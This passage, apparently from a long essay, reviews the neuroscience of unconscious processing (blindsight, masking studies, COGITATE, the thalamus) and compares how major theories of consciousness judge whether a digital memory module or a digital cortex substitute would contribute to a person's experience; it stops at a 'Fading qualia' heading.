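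Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such tests, shows how this could happen. Suppose that the evidence for a flash varies at random from trial to trial, and that a real flash raises it by an average of d′ standard deviations. If d′ = 1 and a cautious person says "yes" only when the evidence is 2.5 standard deviations above its usual level, they report about 7% of the flashes. In a forced choice between two moments, one with a flash and one without, they can simply pick the moment with more evidence. They will then be right with probability

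Φ(d′/√2) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 76%,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The same weak signal makes the person look nearly blind in one test and fairly capable in the other.

Caution doesn't explain everything, though. In 1997 Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured a blindsight patient's sensitivity using d′, which a cautious threshold doesn't affect. His sensitivity was higher in the forced-choice test than in the yes-or-no test, while people with normal sight showed no such gap. But in 2008 Morten Overgaard and colleagues gave another patient a four-point scale from "not seen" to "clearly seen", and her accuracy rose with her ratings. She seemed to have some experience that a yes-or-no question had missed. Both results come from single patients, and blindsight may well differ between people.

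Some blindsight patients may have no visual experience at all in the damaged part of their field. But they see far less than other people by any measure, and they seldom use the visual information unless prompted. Blindsight is therefore not an example of full, ordinary vision without experience.

### Arithmetic and reasoning

Comparing a number with 5 takes one step, but in 2012 Asael Sklar, Ran Hassin and colleagues reported that people could do sums with several steps without awareness. They showed rapidly changing coloured patterns to one eye, which can keep a picture shown to the other eye out of awareness for a second or more. The hidden picture was a sum such as 9 − 3 − 4. A visible number then appeared, and people read it aloud slightly faster when it was the correct answer. The effect appeared for subtraction but not for addition. In 2013 Hassin argued that unconscious processes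 can perform every basic high-level function that conscious ones can.

Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann reanalysed the arithmetic data in 2018 and found the evidence much weaker. When they allowed for some target numbers being quicker to read than others, only a faint effect remained, and the data did not support the claimed difference between subtraction and addition. They also cited a failed attempt to repeat the experiment. David Shanks had raised a more general problem in 2017. Researchers often test afterwards whether each participant could see the hidden items, and keep only the participants who scored at chance. Someone who partly saw the items can score at chance through bad luck, so some of the remaining participants may have been partly aware.

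The same 2012 paper reported that people could read short phrases without awareness, because nonsensical phrases such as "I ironed coffee" became visible through the flashing patterns sooner than sensible ones. Hugh Rabagliati and colleagues could not reproduce this result in 2018.

In 2009, Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene tested more directly whether people can combine two operations without awareness. People had to add 2 to a digit, or subtract 2 from it, and then compare the result with 5. When the digit was hidden, they could still do the arithmetic or the comparison alone somewhat better than chance, but they could not use the result of the arithmetic in the comparison. This suggests that the brain has trouble combining steps unconsciously even when it can do each one.

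Hidden stimuli are weak, however, and their effects fade quickly, so longer reasoning may fail because the signal runs out. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues avoided this problem in 2006 by presenting all the information consciously. Participants read 12 facts about each of four cars, then either thought about the choice for four minutes or solved anagrams. The anagram group chose the best car more often, which the researchers attributed to unconscious thought. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues repeated the test with 399 people in 2015 and found no such advantage. Without that advantage, there is no need to assume that the anagram group reasoned unconsciously, because they may have relied on impressions they formed while reading.

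On the present evidence, a human brain probably can't do much reasoning that takes many dependent steps without awareness, though this isn't proven. People sometimes wake up with the solution to a problem, but no reliable experiment has shown that they worked through such steps while unaware of it.

A computer program can run through millions of steps, each depending on earlier ones. If a digital component planned a week's travel, checked the plan against someone's budget and revised it without any experience, it would be doing something that no part of a living brain is known to do unconsciously. The cerebellum and the masked-number experiments show that specialised jobs can be done without awareness, which supports the idea that a component with such a job would be unconscious because of its role. They provide much less evidence about a component that reasons.

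Experiments on people alone cannot decide whether long reasoning requires experience in any system, or whether human brains just happen to pass results from one step to the next using a process that involves it. They therefore do not show that the component must have experience. A pocket calculator is evidence for the second possibility, if one accepts that it feels nothing, because it can solve 9 − 3 − 4.

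### The front or the back of the cortex

Researchers have also compared responses to seen and unseen stimuli to look for the parts of the cortex that produce experience. Stockart and colleagues describe a masking study in which electrodes inside the skulls of ten epilepsy patients recorded an early response in visual areas whether or not a word was masked. About 200 milliseconds after the word appeared, the response in those areas became stronger for unmasked words. Unmasked words also produced longer-lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes involved in planning and decisions. Both the front and the back of the cortex responded differently to masked and unmasked words, and researchers disagree about which difference reflects the experience itself.

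Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017), in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front or in the Back?*, argue that they are in the back. They cite Patient A, a man who lost most of both frontal lobes to surgery. When he toured a neurological institute, the two distinguished neurologists in his group noticed nothing unusual about him for more than an hour. Damage to the back of the brain can remove particular kinds of experience, such as the perception of faces, but there is little evidence that frontal damage does so. Electrically stimulating the back also changes what people see or feel much more reliably than stimulating the front.

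In the companion paper, Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau replied that a few negative findings should not rule out a role for the front of the brain in consciousness. Surgeons rarely remove the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides, and Patient A kept some of his frontal lobes. Brain scans can miss activity that electrodes in individual areas pick up. Stockart and colleagues note that recordings from animals have shown clear prefrontal activity even when the animal makes no report.

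Human recordings have since provided some evidence for both sides. *The involvement of the human prefrontal cortex in the emergence of visual awareness* reports activity related to seeing in the prefrontal cortex 200 to 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, in a task designed to separate seeing from preparing a movement. That is early enough to be part of the experience, but the activity could also reflect deciding what was seen, which the task still required. In a study of 29 patients, Stockart's group trained a program to tell seen faces from unseen ones using brain activity, then tested it while people looked at fainter and stronger faces without reporting anything. The program could distinguish the fainter faces from the stronger ones using activity in visual areas on the underside of the brain, but not using activity in the frontal or parietal cortex. This favours the view that awareness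 arises at the back of the brain, although a stronger face also produces a stronger signal in visual areas whether or not anyone experiences it.

#### The COGITATE experiment

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Integrated information theory locates experience mainly at the back of the cortex, while global neuronal workspace theory gives the prefrontal cortex a central role. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each predicted and what would count as failure. Neutral researchers, known as the COGITATE consortium, then ran the experiment.

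The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button for a few targets and could ignore the rest. The researchers scanned 120 people with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, and recorded the brain's magnetic fields in another 102. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull.

| Question | Integrated information theory predicted | Global workspace theory predicted | Main result |
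|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about the picture? | Chiefly at the back | Also in the prefrontal cortex | Category in both; the direction a face pointed almost only at the back |
| How long does activity last? | As long as the picture, at the back | A burst when the picture appears and another when it goes, at the front | Some lasting activity at the back; no predicted second burst at the front |
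| Which areas work in step? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back; a brief link to the front on a secondary measure |

Using recordings from electrodes inside the skull, a program could tell faces from objects with over 95% accuracy from activity at the back of the brain and about 70% from activity at the front. Guessing would give 50%. Combining the two was no more accurate than using the back alone. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the two bursts of activity that workspace theory predicted. Poor equipment probably doesn't explain this, because many of the same electrodes responded strongly when the picture first appeared.

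Some results also conflicted with the back-of-cortex theory. Its supporters had predicted that visual areas would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the areas did not. Only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, so the recordings may have missed some synchrony. Information about which way a face was turned also faded after half a second, while the person was still looking at it.

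The results weaken the claim that the prefrontal cortex carries every detail of what people see. They do less to show where the brain processes seen and unseen pictures differently, because every picture was clearly visible. Some of the information at the back of the brain may come from unconscious processing of the picture. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but reply that they set out to test the theories' predictions, which did not require unseen pictures. They also had no recordings from single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the same two theories in monkeys and mice.

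Nearly all of this research is about vision. Even if the back of the cortex produces visual experience, it may not also produce the experience of planning, and planning is closer than vision to what a digital component might take over.

### The thalamus

The cortex alone may not be able to determine whether a person becomes aware of something, since cortex that surgeons cut off from the thalamus falls into a sleep-like state. In 2025 Zepeng Fang and colleagues recorded directly from the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex of five people who had electrodes in their brains because of chronic headaches. The patients looked for striped patterns so faint that they saw them only some of the time, and answered with an eye movement. The researchers matched the eye movements for seen and unseen patterns so that they would not explain differences in brain activity.

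According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, activity in two groups of cells in the thalamus, the intralaminar and medial nuclei, differed between seen and unseen patterns earlier and more strongly than activity in the prefrontal cortex did. A rhythm of 2 to 8 cycles per second in these nuclei also drove coordination between the thalamus and the prefrontal cortex. Fang's group concluded that the nuclei act as a gate for conscious perception.

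They did not record from the back of the cortex, so they could not tell whether visual areas distinguished the patterns even earlier. The patients also reported what they saw on every trial, and Stockart and colleagues warn that some of the activity may reflect the reporting. A gate could also help determine whether a person sees something without itself producing the experience. Another study, *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex precede human visual perception*, recorded thalamic activity in six patients and found that its rhythm predicted how well they would do on an upcoming visual test, which fits the idea that the thalamus prepares the cortex to see.

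If Fang's group is right, engineers who connected a synthetic neocortex only to a person's own cortex might leave out an important connection to the thalamus. The person might become aware of the synthetic neocortex's results only when their thalamus let them through.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister compare how much information people take in with how much they use. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or two words a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

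2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Other skills give similar figures. One champion studied a Rubik's cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, or nearly 12 per second. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects, so 10 is a rough typical value.

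They compare this with about a billion bits per second from the senses, a hundred million times as much. The ratio depends on where one measures. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, which would make the ratio a million. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the rate for behaviour would be much higher if it included the unconscious signals that people use to stand and walk.

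The figure of 10 bits per second counts only differences that matter to a task, so it doesn't measure how much a person experiences. The typist may have a headache and hear rain on the window, but neither adds to the count unless it changes the text. Zheng and Meister leave out dreaming, which can be vivid, because they cannot define a rate for it. People can also produce bits without experience. If a blindsight patient correctly guessed every two seconds which of two places held a light, he would produce half a bit per second about something he says he doesn't see.

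Zheng and Meister say the feeling that a whole scene is sharp and colourful is an illusion, because people make out little detail away from the centre of their gaze and remember little of a scene once they close their eyes. These tests show that people take in and remember less than they think, but they don't settle how much people experience at the time. The disagreement over Block's unnoticed drill is about the same question.

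The estimate is more useful as a guide to what a digital component could add to someone's deliberate actions. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) recounts Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that talking through a brain implant with a huge number of channels might be no faster than a phone call. A component might process billions of bits and pass on only a few, but that alone would not make its work unconscious. The visual system also takes in far more than people act on, and some of its work is probably part of what they consciously see.

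## What theories of consciousness say about a digital component

Experiments can show which brain processes accompany experience, but explaining why requires a theory. An example makes the theories easier to compare. A woman has a digital memory module that stores her diary, photographs and messages. When she tries to recall the name of the restaurant where she ate on her first night in Lisbon, her brain sends a request through an implant, the module searches its records, and the name comes to mind. Her brain is intact, so the module is an addition. Later, surgeons replace a large piece of her cortex with a digital substitute that gives the same outputs as the tissue for the same inputs. Both devices run on conventional computer chips.

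The theories give different answers partly because they tie consciousness to different features of a brain. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts the theories by level of description: outward behaviour, computation, physical cause and effect, the living organism, and the organism in its environment. A device can match brain tissue at one level and differ at the next.

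### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in the 1980s, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux and colleagues developed it into a theory of the brain. In their account, many specialised processors work unconsciously at the same time, on tasks such as recognising faces or analysing grammar. Neurons with long connections, many of them in the prefrontal and parietal cortex, form a workspace that can hold very little at once, so the processors compete for it. When one signal wins, its activity suddenly becomes strong and self-sustaining, and the workspace broadcasts the information to the other processors. The person can then describe it, remember it and plan with it. According to the theory, this wide availability makes the information conscious.

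The memory module would be one more specialised processor. It might compare thousands of records and send back a name, which then competes for access to the workspace with whatever the woman is seeing and hearing. If the name enters the workspace, she experiences it. The search never does, so it is unconscious because of its role, as it would be if living neurons had done it.

The answer could change if the module did more than deliver a result. In Dehaene's account, the visual areas that represent a face keep exchanging signals with the workspace while the person sees the face, and their activity is part of the conscious state. If the module held a photograph of the restaurant and kept exchanging signals with the workspace for as long as the woman pictured it, the module would be doing a job her visual cortex normally does.

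Suppose the digital substitute replaces the tissue that forms the workspace. If it lets signals compete, sustains the winner and broadcasts it, it does the job that the theory identifies with consciousness. Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider argued in 2017 that consciousness results from specific computations. If they are right, a chip could do that job. But someone could accept the workspace theory of human brains and still think that only a workspace made of neurons produces experience. The theory is also in some doubt as an account of human brains, because the COGITATE experiment did not find the second burst of frontal activity that the theory's supporters had predicted.

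### Higher-order theories

A driver on a familiar road may brake at a red light without noticing that she has seen it. According to higher-order theories, which the philosopher David Rosenthal helped to develop, her seeing becomes conscious only when she also represents herself as seeing red. Lau has proposed a version in which the brain checks whether its sensory signals reflect the world, imagination or noise. Supporters usually place this monitoring in the prefrontal cortex.

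The woman's brain represents her as remembering a restaurant, but it does not represent the module comparing one diary entry with the next, so the search is again unconscious by role. Engineers might be able to make some of the module's intermediate steps conscious, without altering the search, by letting her brain monitor them as it monitors its own memories.

In these theories, a digital substitute for the monitoring tissue would count as conscious if monitoring is a computation and performing it is enough for consciousness. A substitute for visual cortex plays a smaller role because it supplies the states that the brain monitors. It could therefore support normal vision even if chips cannot produce experience, as long as living tissue did the monitoring.

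### Recurrent processing theory

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme links experience to feedback between brain areas. When a picture appears, signals first sweep forward from early visual areas to later ones in roughly a tenth of a second. This sweep is enough to categorise the picture, but Lamme thinks it is unconscious. In his view, experience arises when the later areas send signals back and the areas influence one another in loops. He argues that masking works because the pattern that follows the picture disrupts these loops. Since the loops can stay within the visual cortex, a person could experience something without being able to report it, as Block thought happened with the unnoticed drill.

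If the memory module only passes signals forward from a request to a name, the theory implies that it is unconscious. But search programs often repeat steps and feed results back into earlier stages. Lamme's evidence concerns loops between sensory areas of the cortex, so it gives little guidance on whether feedback in a program would also count. If it did, the module might have a separate consciousness. Even a thermostat has feedback, though, so without some further condition the theory would apply almost everywhere.

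The program in a digital substitute for visual cortex could reproduce every loop in the tissue while the chip carried out the steps one after another. One of the main disagreements between computational functionalism and integrated information theory is whether a loop in a program counts as much toward consciousness as a loop in the wiring.

### Computational functionalism

Computational functionalism is the view that the right computational organisation is enough for experience. If both this view and one of the three theories above are true, a digital substitute that performs the function central to that theory will contribute to the woman's experience. The memory module remains unconscious, because functionalism doesn't imply that every computation is conscious.

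Matching the tissue's outputs may not be sufficient. Programmers can sort a list by swapping neighbouring items until they are in order, or by sorting small groups and merging them. Both methods give the same list. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, use sorting to explain why a functionalist might think that consciousness depends on the method and not only on the result. An extreme case is a lookup table, which stores a ready-made output for every possible input. For a piece of tissue with only 100 incoming fibres, each active or silent, the table would need

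2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰

entries for a single moment. Nobody could build such a table for a piece of cortex, but if someone did, it would give the right outputs without competition, monitoring or feedback. None of the three theories gives a reason to think it would be conscious.

#### Whether a computation is in the machine or in its description

Critics of functionalism, including the philosophers John Searle and Hilary Putnam, have argued that a physical system performs a computation only if someone interprets it as doing so. An observer could read the same changing voltage as Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or as a series of share prices. But whether the woman feels something can't depend on how an engineer interprets her implant.

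Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, accept that such labels cannot produce consciousness, but deny that computation consists only of labels. Whether a voltage opens the next transistor depends on the circuit, not on the convention of calling that voltage "1". They propose two necessary but not sufficient conditions for a computation to matter for consciousness. It must belong to the system regardless of what people call the system's states, and its parts must influence one another in ways that show up when someone disturbs them.

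A companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), applies the idea to simulated brains. Kanai and Ma compare systems by how each possible disturbance, internal or external, would change every measurable part. A lookup table fails this comparison because disturbing one of its entries does not have the widespread effects that disturbing a neuron has. They conclude that if experience depends on this internal organisation, any system that has the organisation has the experience, including a simulation. They do not claim that present computers have it.

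This standard is stricter than functional equivalence. To meet it, engineers would have to reproduce the tissue's internal workings in the woman's digital cortex, as well as the signals it sends to neighbouring tissue.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi began with experience and asked what a physical system would need in order to have it. Someone who reads "honeymoon" has a single experience of the word, not separate experiences of "honey" and "moon". Tononi infers that the physical basis of an experience must also form a whole, with parts that affect one another so much that dividing them would destroy something. Φ (phi) measures how much would be destroyed.

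#### What Φ measures

A simplified calculation gives the idea. Two switches can each be on or off, and at every tick of a clock each copies the other. Anyone who knows both states now can predict both next states, which amounts to 2 bits of information. But the present state of one switch gives no information about its own next state, since that depends on the other switch. The pair therefore has

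2 − (0 + 0) = 2 bits

of information that the separate switches lack. If each switch copied itself instead, each would give 1 bit about its own future, and the result would be 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. The pair would then be two separate things.

The full calculation also works backwards in time. It compares every way of dividing the system and uses the division that makes the least difference. It also requires influence in both directions across that division, a condition the simplified version leaves out. A network in which signals only move forward therefore has a Φ of zero, even if it recognises faces well. The cerebellum should also have a low Φ, because its small modules work largely independently of one another. This is how the theory explains why the cerebellum seems to add so little experience, although it contains four fifths of the brain's neurons.

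#### Why only the maximum counts

Parts of a brain overlap with larger and smaller parts, and nearly all of them integrate some information. To avoid finding countless overlapping minds in one head, the theory includes an exclusion rule. *Integrated information theory* (Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version, which uses a related quantity, φₛ, to identify the conscious system and Φ to measure how much experience it has. A set of parts is conscious only if its φₛ is higher than that of every overlapping set. Supporters call such a set a complex.

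Tononi and Koch (2014) illustrate the rule with two people talking. Their paper, *Consciousness*, uses an earlier version of the theory, with Φ for both purposes. The speakers affect each other, so together they have some integrated information, but far less than either brain has alone, so there are two experiences and no third one belonging to the pair. Their numerical example has five small networks with weak links between them. Each network has a Φ of 0.19 and the whole has 0.03, so each network is conscious to a tiny degree and the whole is not conscious.

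#### Why a conventional computer breaks into fragments

According to this theory, software has no consciousness of its own, because only physical parts can affect one another, so one has to examine the chips. Each transistor connects directly to only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that a computer would break down into many tiny complexes, each lasting about one tick of its clock. Albantakis and Tononi (2021), in *What we are is more than what we do*, add that this would be true whatever program the computer ran.

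Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, worked through the idea with pairs of systems built from simple on-off units. In each pair, a basic stored-program computer simulated the other system so exactly that the two were functionally equivalent. According to the theory, they were still not equivalent in experience, whatever the simulated system did. The reason lies in the computer's wiring, which would stay the same even if a different program made it simulate something else.

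Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer. This comparison works only if experience is like gravity. But some simulations do what the original does. A simulated pocket calculator, for example, really adds. Kanai and Ma therefore reply that calling something a simulation proves nothing until a critic says which structure it lacks. According to integrated information theory, the missing structure is the pattern of physical influence between parts, so the disagreement is about whether experience depends on that pattern at the level of the transistors.

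#### The rule applied to a brain with a digital part

The memory module would be outside the woman's experience. Tononi and Koch report that, in simulations, pathways into and out of the main complex, and loops that leave it and return, can affect it without being part of it. The module forms such a loop, so its place in the wiring could exclude it even if it were made of living neurons. The conventional chip is another reason to exclude it, because the chip would not form a large complex even by itself. Under the theory, however, the module would not be completely unconscious, because each of its tiny complexes would have some minimal experience.

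If the digital substitute for cortex ran on a conventional computer, it would break up too. The woman's main complex would shrink to the tissue she still had, and she would lose the experience that the missing tissue had supported. Her behaviour would stay the same, because the substitute produces the same outputs as the tissue it replaced. Murray Shanahan objected to this kind of consequence in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), with an argument about gradually replacing neurons that the next section covers.

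But the theory has no objection to silicon as such. Albantakis and Tononi write that an artificial silicon brain with nearly the same causal structure as a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Such a brain would need physical units that influenced one another much as neurons do. A component built in this way might have a separate consciousness or join the woman's, depending on the strength of the link. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her brain alone has a φₛ of 10 and the component alone has 6:

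| φₛ of brain and component together | What is conscious |
|---|---|
| 4 | The brain and the component, separately |
| 9 | The brain and the component, separately |
| 11 | One system made of both |

As engineers widened the link, there would still be two experiences until the joint value passed 10, when they would suddenly become one. Tononi and Koch predict the reverse for the corpus callosum. If its fibres gradually became less effective, at some point a minimal further change would split one experience into two. On this theory, a person who gained a well-built artificial hemisphere would absorb it suddenly rather than gradually.

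#### How much weight the theory can bear

Researchers have done the full Φ calculation only for small, artificial systems, and nobody has calculated Φ for a brain or a real computer. Barrett and colleagues argue that nobody can at present, because the formulas require a system whose next state depends only on its current one. In the usual models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier ones. The claim that a conventional computer breaks into fragments is therefore an extrapolation, and Tononi and Koch write only that they "suspect" it.

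The best evidence for the theory comes from measuring the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. The response becomes simpler in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, as the theory predicts. Barrett and colleagues point out that this measure is a proxy for Φ and that the results also fit other theories.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, found that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain even if all the gates were inactive, which many people think is absurd. Barrett and colleagues answer that the grid's experience would be minimal in other ways, since it would consist of an unchanging empty space. That makes the result less strange, but the theory still implies that an idle grid has an experience and that a detailed simulation of a human brain has almost none.

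### Biological naturalism

According to integrated information theory, a digital component has little experience because of how its parts connect. Biological naturalists focus instead on the fact that the component isn't alive. Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, defines biological naturalism as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

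#### Seth's arguments

Seth argues, in part, that people overestimate the chance of conscious machines. Humans are both intelligent and conscious, so we expect the two to go together, and fluent language strengthens that expectation. This explains why people might believe in conscious computers without good reason, but doesn't show that the belief is false.

He also questions whether computation covers everything a brain does. In the standard sense, which goes back to Alan Turing, a computation is a series of rule-governed changes to symbols. Only the order of the steps matters, so a program that runs at half speed performs the same computation. But brains depend on exact timing, on electrical fields that vary continuously, and on chemicals that drift between cells. A computer can generally only approximate such processes. If experience depends on one of them, running the right program will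 not be enough. Some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, also require particular materials.

Seth's positive argument starts from the view that perception consists of the brain's predictions about the causes of its sensory signals. The most basic predictions concern the body, such as its temperature and blood chemistry, and help keep it alive. In his view, emotions and the feeling of being a self are how we experience this regulation. The regulation continues down to single cells, which, unlike chips, must constantly rebuild themselves to keep existing. He sees no level at which one could remove the living material and keep what matters for consciousness.

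This argument gives a reason to connect feeling with life, but the connection could be historical. Feeling may have evolved because it helped animals survive, and the same mechanism might work in something that is not alive. Seth does not claim to rule out conscious machines. He thinks they become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things, and he allows that life need not be based on carbon.

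In his view, both of the woman's devices would be unconscious because of their substrate. The substitute's effect on her own experience is less clear, because the definition of biological naturalism leaves open whether experience depends on the life of the whole organism or on living processes in the particular tissue that supports each experience. A person with a digital piece of cortex is still a living system, as is a person with an artificial heart, so she might keep all of her experience if it depends on the whole organism. She would lose some if it depends on the particular tissue.

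#### Meat and computational role

*Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, a 2025 paper by Ned Block, distinguishes computational roles from the mechanisms that fill them. A computational role is what a state does in a system, such as storing a colour or combining two signals. In brains, these roles are filled by biological mechanisms below the level of the computation, which are the "meat" of the title. Block argues that most theories of consciousness ignore the possibility that experience requires those mechanisms. A digital cortex would fill the same roles without them.

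His contrast also affects judgements about animals. An advanced computer is a better candidate for consciousness than a simple animal that does little complicated processing if roles matter most, but a worse one if meat matters most. Every creature that people confidently regard as conscious has both, so observing them cannot show which one is necessary.

#### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend a position between functionalism and biological naturalism, which they call biological computationalism. They think that consciousness is a matter of computation, but that brains compute in a way digital computers do not. Brains combine discrete events, such as the firing of a neuron, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry. The brain's levels of organization are also hard to separate, because processes inside a cell affect the network and activity in the network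 changes the cell. The brain therefore has no program that engineers could copy without also copying the hardware. Limits on energy shape how all these processes work together.

On this view, the woman's digital cortex would lack the right kind of computation, even if it gave the right outputs. A non-biological device that computed the way brain tissue does might have it. Campero and colleagues distinguish rejecting digital consciousness from rejecting computational functionalism. Someone could think that the mind is a computation but that it has to be analogue, or could reject functionalism and still think that certain digital hardware could be conscious.

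#### Why a difference need not matter

Brains differ from computers in many ways, including some, such as weight, that nobody thinks experience depends on. Showing that brains have continuous fields, or that their levels are hard to separate, therefore does not show that a device without these features would feel nothing. That conclusion also requires an argument that experience depends on them.

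SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's argument, asks those who think consciousness requires biology to identify the crucial mechanism and say why technology could not provide it. If the mechanism matters because of what it contributes to the brain's processing, another material might make the same contribution. Supporters of the biological view can cite experiments in which changing the brain's chemistry, for example with anaesthetics, changes experience. A functionalist can explain these results equally well, because anaesthetics also change which neurons fire and when.

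I don't think this reply defeats biological naturalism, because it also applies to functionalists, who have not shown which computations produce experience or why computation should produce it at all. But the reply does show that the known differences between brains and chips are not yet evidence that a digital component would be unconscious.

### Theories that place feeling below the cortex

Merker and Solms hold that experience begins in the upper brainstem. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp reached a similar view by electrically stimulating structures deep in the brains of animals. The animals showed fear, rage or eager searching, and they worked to turn some kinds of stimulation on and others off. He concluded that these structures generate raw feelings, which the cortex then elaborates.

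If these theories are right, the memory module is unconscious because of its role, like much of the cortex's own work. The digital cortex is also less of a threat to her experience than it is on most other views. Suppose chips cannot feel anything, but the substitute sends the brainstem exactly the signals the tissue used to send. If the cortex only supplies information to a system that does the feeling, her experience might not change at all. If the cortex produces some of the experience itself, as it might when it makes experience richer, she would lose that part and keep a more basic kind of feeling. Merker's evidence mostly concerns whether people and animals stay conscious without a cortex, and it does not distinguish between these possibilities.

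Replacing the upper brainstem would be much riskier, though the region is so small that replacing it would hardly change the digital share by most measures. Even here, living tissue does not necessarily have an advantage under these theories. Solms thinks feeling comes from a system regulating its own needs, and in *The Hidden Spring* (2021) he proposed trying to build an artificial system that feels.

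### The verdicts compared

The table covers conventional chips and a digital substitute that does the job central to each theory. Its entries for the workspace, higher-order and recurrent processing theories also depend on computational functionalism being true.

| Theory | Memory module | Digital substitute for cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Unconscious by role | Contributes to the person's experience |
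| Higher-order | Unconscious by role, unless the brain monitors its steps | Contributes to the person's experience |
| Recurrent processing | Unconscious if signals only move forward; otherwise unclear | Contributes if loops in a program count |
| Integrated information | Outside the person's experience; tiny separate experiences at most | The same, so the person loses experience |
| Biological naturalism | Unconscious by substrate | Unconscious by substrate; effect on the person unclear |
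| Biological computationalism | Unconscious by substrate | Unconscious by substrate |
| Feeling below the cortex | Unconscious by role | Basic feeling continues; effect on richer experience unclear |

The theories largely agree about the module, though for different reasons. They disagree about the substitute, and much of that disagreement is about functionalism rather than which part of the brain does what.

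Someone who is unsure which theory is true can still estimate the chance that a component is conscious. Chandaria and colleagues propose averaging the answers, with more weight on the levels of description that one thinks more likely to matter. Suppose a person thinks a digital cortex would have a 90% chance of being conscious if computation is what matters, 5% if physical causal structure is, and 10% if being a living organism is. With weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, the overall figure is

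0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.1 ≈ 0.49.

With weights of 20%, 40% and 40%, it falls to 0.24. These numbers are invented, but Chandaria and colleagues found the same sensitivity when they assessed present language models. Their results ran from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 depending on the assumptions, and they present them as a demonstration of the method, not as a measured range.

### What experts expect

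Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They asked how likely it was that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience. The median answer was 90%. They also asked about particular kinds of system:

| Kind of system | Median | Mean |
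|---|---|---|
| Brain simulations | 88% | 81% |
| Other designs, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 76% |
| Machine learning systems | 70% | 65% |

Brain simulations are the closest of these to a digital substitute for cortex. According to integrated information theory, a brain simulation running on a conventional computer would have almost no experience, so most of the participants evidently gave that conclusion little weight. Nobody asked them about a component that worked as part of a living brain. The machine learning figure doesn't apply to the memory module either, because the question was whether some machine learning system could be conscious, and a program that searches a diary would be a poor candidate.

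Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who already took digital minds seriously. They also cite a 2020 survey of philosophers of mind in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness, but only 36% accepted or leaned towards it. The two results are compatible, since a philosopher can reject functionalism and still think that some computer could be conscious. But the 36% is a better guide to how many specialists accept the assumption behind the claim that a digital cortex would preserve experience because it performs the right computation.

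## The argument from replacing neurons one by one

The best-known argument for functionalism is a thought experiment, because nobody has built a digital cortex to test whether it feels anything. The question is what would happen to a person's experience if surgeons replaced their neurons with chips, one at a time. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives the standard version.

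Chalmers defends the claim that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. Describing a system's organisation means listing its components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each one's next state depends on the others and on signals from outside. The description has to be detailed enough to determine what the system would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks a neuron-by-neuron description of the brain is probably detailed enough. A copy of a brain with a chip in place of each neuron would share the original's organisation. A lookup table for the whole cortex would not, even if it gave the same outputs, because nothing in it corresponds to the individual neurons.

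### Fading qualia

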